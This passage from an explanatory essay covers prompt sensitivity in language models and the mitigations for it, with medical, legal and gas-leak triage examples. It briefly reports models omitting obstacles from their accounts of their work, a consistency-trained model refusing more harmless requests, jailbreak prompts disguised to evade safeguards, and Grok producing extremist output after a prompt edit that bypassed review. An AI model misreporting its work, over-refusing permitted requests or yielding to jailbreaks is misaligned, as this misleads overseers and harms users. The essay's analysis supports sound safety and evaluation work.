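| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
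| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

Claude was not more robust in general. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used 16 variants of the original study's own asthma prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time and Claude Opus 4.6 only seven times. The paper's title overstates the result, since the models got about 30% of the natural messages wrong. The researchers tested the models directly rather than through ChatGPT Health, so they can't rule out that the product itself performed badly.

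The gas company's prompt also requires the model to choose between "urgent" and "routine". Its engineer could ask the model to describe the danger first and assign the label in a second step. Whether this helps depends on the model, so the company would have to test both designs.

### Contracts and statutes

Courts have begun to consider language models as evidence of what words ordinarily mean. In a 2024 insurance case, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and the answer was yes. Newsom suggested in a separate opinion that such answers might help judges interpret texts, although the court decided the case on another point.

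The usefulness of this evidence depends on whether another lawyer would get the same answer by asking in different words. *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama et al., 2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion about the same legal text. The models' judgments correlated only weakly to moderately with people's, and the correlation varied with the model and the question. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) likewise found that interpretations were highly sensitive to phrasing, the choice of model and how the researcher extracted an answer.

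Both studies predate the current models, but their results still expose a problem that doesn't arise in the same way in medicine, because opposing lawyers have an incentive to search for a favourable wording. If a model reads a clause in the insurer's favour under 20% of reasonable phrasings, an insurer that tries ten independently chosen phrasings has an 89% chance of finding at least one favourable reading ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). A court that sees only the successful prompt can't tell how many others failed. Requiring the parties to agree on a set of phrasings in advance and disclose all the answers would make the evidence more informative, though it wouldn't make the model's reading legally correct.

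### When the deployer's context is at fault

Users and litigants control only part of the context. In two incidents in 2025, xAI attributed the behaviour of its chatbot Grok on the social network X to text the company itself had supplied.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m., had bypassed its review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock.

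In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to the bot, and said that the underlying language model was not involved. The update had been active for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions in turn. They singled out the instructions not to worry about offending people, to match the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these made the bot reinforce extremist views in users' posts. This resembles the experiments in which Gemini continued harmful advice mainly when the prompt presented it as behaviour to follow.

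Both accounts come from the company responsible. The claim that the model was not involved is too strong, because a prompt has an effect only through a model, and other models might have handled the same lines differently. But the accounts show why ordinary software controls matter for prompts. In May, one edit changed a product used by millions without any retraining. In July, reviewers who only read the instructions might not have foreseen their effect when combined with extremist posts.

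Testing a model in a different setting from the one its users have can also lead to disputes about how the product behaves. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. Claude had the highest error rate, about one in three. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web version.

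If those results are comparable, the missing safeguards don't explain the errors. But the objection is reasonable in principle, because a chat product can have a system prompt, a search tool and filters that the developer interface lacks. Anyone testing a product should therefore record which interface they used and repeat a sample of the questions on the version the public sees.

### Instructions as a safeguard

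The same sensitivity to context lets deployers improve behaviour with little effort. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions without retraining. The underlying tendency remained, however, so a product without those instructions would not benefit.

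Warnings can also help with false information. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which researchers put one invented disease, symptom or test into each of a set of fictional patient cases. The models often explained the invented term confidently, but did so less often when the prompt included a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. In the published study (Omar and colleagues, 2025), the caution reduced the average rate at which six models elaborated on the false details from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. The caution is easy to add but does not prevent all such errors.

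Templates help users supply what a model needs. *Enhancing AI Chatbot Responses in Health Care* (2025) tested a structured prompt for questions about head and neck surgery, using GPT-4o, which is now outdated. Surgeons' median rating of the answers rose from 24 to 27.5 out of 30, with the largest gains on clinical scenarios and patients' questions.

Going further and rewriting every patient's message in clinical language could create a different error. In a study of medical misinformation described in Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, models accepted false claims about 9% of the time when the claims were in casual language, but 46% of the time when the same claims were in formal clinical language. Rewriting could therefore make a patient's true symptoms easier to interpret, but also make the model more likely to accept a patient's mistaken belief. Labelling each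 statement as reported by the patient and keeping the original message beside the summary would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### Asking in several ways

Averaging over prompts treats each wording as a separate opinion. Software rewrites the query in several ways, runs the model on each version and takes the majority answer. If each of five versions is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

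$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.8^j\, 0.2^{5-j} \approx 94\%$$

If each version is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right, but makes errors more consistent on questions it usually gets wrong.

*Ask Me Anything* (Arora and colleagues, 2022) tested a more elaborate version of this. It reworded each question in several ways and combined the answers according to their estimated reliability. This improved performance across many open models by an average of 10.2% over ordinary few-shot prompting. Those models are old, and the method needed several model calls per answer.

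A majority vote has to combine answers to different wordings of a prompt, because repeating the same wording cancels only random variation. *Sense and Sensitivity* took the majority of three runs of each prompt, and the effect of tone remained. Different wordings can still produce the same error if the model misunderstands the topic. Long free-text answers have no simple majority, so combining them requires another model or a person.

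Because a missed leak is far worse than an unnecessary visit, the gas company might do better to treat a message as urgent if any of five versions returns "urgent", instead of requiring a majority. If errors are independent and each version misses 20% of real leaks, all five miss only 0.03% of them. But if each version also wrongly flags 5% of routine messages, the rule flags 23% of them. Errors made by the same model are rarely independent, so the real reduction in missed leaks would probably be smaller.

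### Optimising the prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation searches for one better prompt, much as the search for spurious prompts did, instead of combining several. In that comparison, the optimiser PromptWizard beat the best general-purpose prompt on the two larger models but not on the two smaller ones. The search can require many model calls. For example, testing 96 candidates on 200 questions takes 19,200 calls, not counting any final validation.

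Choosing prompts only by their accuracy on the original questions can also sacrifice robustness. Suppose prompt A scores 92% on clean messages and 70% on messages with typos, while prompt B scores 90% and 86%. A search that uses only clean messages would choose A, while one that scores each prompt on its worst realistic variation would choose B. The second search takes more compute and protects only against the variations it includes. The prompt it chooses may also fail after a model upgrade or on another task, as the researchers' spurious prompts did.

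### Changing the weights

Consistency training tries to make the model itself less sensitive. The trainer records the model's answer $y$ to a clean prompt $x$, then trains it to give the same answer to an altered version $\tilde{x}$ by minimising

$$L = -\log P_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) applied the method to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one set of harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards, its compliance rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The trained model also refused more harmless requests, which would be a serious drawback in a medical product.

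This training needs no labelled answers because the model supplies its own targets, but if those targets are wrong, the model can learn to give a wrong answer under every wording. The training may not help with kinds of edits it didn't include, and customers can use it only if the provider lets them train the model. Developers also need to check that the alterations preserve meaning, because a model that learned to treat "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as the same would be dangerous.

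Fine-tuning on task examples removes the need to choose and order demonstrations in the prompt, and it can use far more data than a prompt. When Pelusi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to imitate tables of records, it reproduced the frequencies much better than it did with 100 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning also requires collecting the data, training a new version for each update and checking for side effects such as emergent misalignment. User messages are still part of the context, so their wording can still matter.

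Fine-tuning on general medical material doesn't reliably make a model more robust to rewording. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, compared 16 open medical and general-purpose models of similar families and sizes. They generated ten rewordings of each of 200 medical questions. To keep only rewordings with the same meaning, they used a model to check that the original and the rewording each logically followed from the other. A model judge then refined the selection, and a clinical expert audited it. Some medical models were among the most stable, but others were less stable than their general-purpose counterparts.

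### Fixed versions and regression tests

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. For a prompted model, the team keeps a set of contexts with acceptable answers and reruns it before releasing any change to the model, system prompt, demonstrations or search system. Between changes, the team keeps the version of each fixed, because provider updates would otherwise change the product without any action by the team.

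*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A major reason was that the newer version put formatting marks around the code. A small regression test would have caught the change.

Detecting a rare error takes a much larger test. If all $n$ independent test cases pass, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failures, and the cases have to resemble real use. For the gas company, this means including real messages from frightened customers, with typos and missing words, as well as tidy examples written by the engineer.

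A team that stays on one model version forgoes improvements, and providers eventually retire old models. The inputs can also change while the model stays the same, because users may write new kinds of messages and documents in the search index may change. The team can record the full context sent to the model to help investigate later failures, but in medicine and law those records may contain confidential information.

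### When to abstain and when to ask a person

Abstention sends a case to a person when the model seems likely to be wrong. If an error costs $C_{\text{error}}$ and a human check costs $C_{\text{review}}$, the check is worthwhile when the probability of an error, $q$, satisfies

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If a missed leak costs £100,000, a check costs £5, and the reviewer would catch the error, a check is worthwhile when the probability of a leak exceeds 0.005%, or one in 20,000. To apply that threshold, the system would need to distinguish an error rate of one in 10,000 from one in 50,000.

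A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain. Alkaeed and colleagues found that when they reworded a question, changes in confidence were only weakly associated with changes in the answer. Overall confidence was also only weakly aligned with accuracy, and many models were overconfident. A model can therefore give one diagnosis with high confidence, then a different one just as confidently after a paraphrase. Running several wordings of the question and abstaining when the answers differ tests for this instability directly. This takes more computation and misses errors that every wording produces.

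For the gas company, missing a leak is far worse than raising a false alarm, so it makes more sense to have a person check every message labelled "routine" that mentions a smell, illness or an alarm. The company would save less labour, but a single confident error by the model would no longer be enough for a leak to be dismissed. A simple keyword rule could select these messages. The rule would be brittle too, but an engineer could read it and see what it misses.

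Human review works best when the reviewer can see the original evidence. A doctor who reads only the model's summary may not notice that it omitted a symptom, and a plausible recommendation may sway a doctor who would otherwise have chosen differently. *Sense and Sensitivity* tested physicians and models separately, so it doesn't measure how well they work together. It found that most models recommended too much care, and a system that refers too many patients leaves reviewers less time for the ones who need attention. The Oxford trial also suggests that a person working with a capable model may perform worse than the model alone.

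### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them, which plausibly covers typos and unusual phrasing. High-risk uses include triaging emergency patients, classifying emergency calls, and helping courts interpret the law. The Act also requires human oversight of these systems, but it sets no numerical limit on how much their answers may vary.

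The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but later amendments, known as the digital omnibus, delayed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Until then, a deployer may still have duties under medical device, consumer or product liability law.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 offers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its planned changes, explains how it will test and introduce them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A general chatbot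 usually falls outside this system, even when someone asks it about a rash.

### Does a prompt edit change the system?

In technical terms, an edit to the deployer's standing instructions can alter behaviour as much as a new model might, as the Grok incidents show. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, since extra spaces alone changed some medical advice.

Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The FDA's test likewise depends on how a change affects safety and effectiveness. Neither test exempts a change because it is written in English instead of code. Correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt would probably not qualify, provided that testing finds no important difference, but a one-sentence instruction to send fewer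 patients to hospital could well qualify.

A prompt can determine who is legally responsible for an AI system. A company that uses a system prompt to turn a general-purpose chatbot into a triage tool for emergency patients may change the chatbot's intended purpose and so take on the duties of a provider under the AI Act. The company that trained the model may never have tested it for that use.

Changes that nobody makes by hand are harder to regulate. A patient's message is an input, and treating each one as a new version of the system would make regulation unworkable. But a product that automatically adds the previous day's cases to its prompt as demonstrations is adapting after release, even though its weights stay fixed. A change control plan could specify who may add demonstrations, which tests must pass and how to restore the previous set. If documents change too often to test each change,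 the plan could limit their sources and require monitoring of the results.

A sensible internal rule would be stricter than the legal minimum. Every edit to standing instructions or demonstrations would get a version number and a regression test, but only edits that affect safety or purpose would need a full reassessment. This would slow the quick fixes that make prompting attractive. The delay may not be worthwhile for a marketing assistant, but for the gas company it is minor compared with a missed leak.
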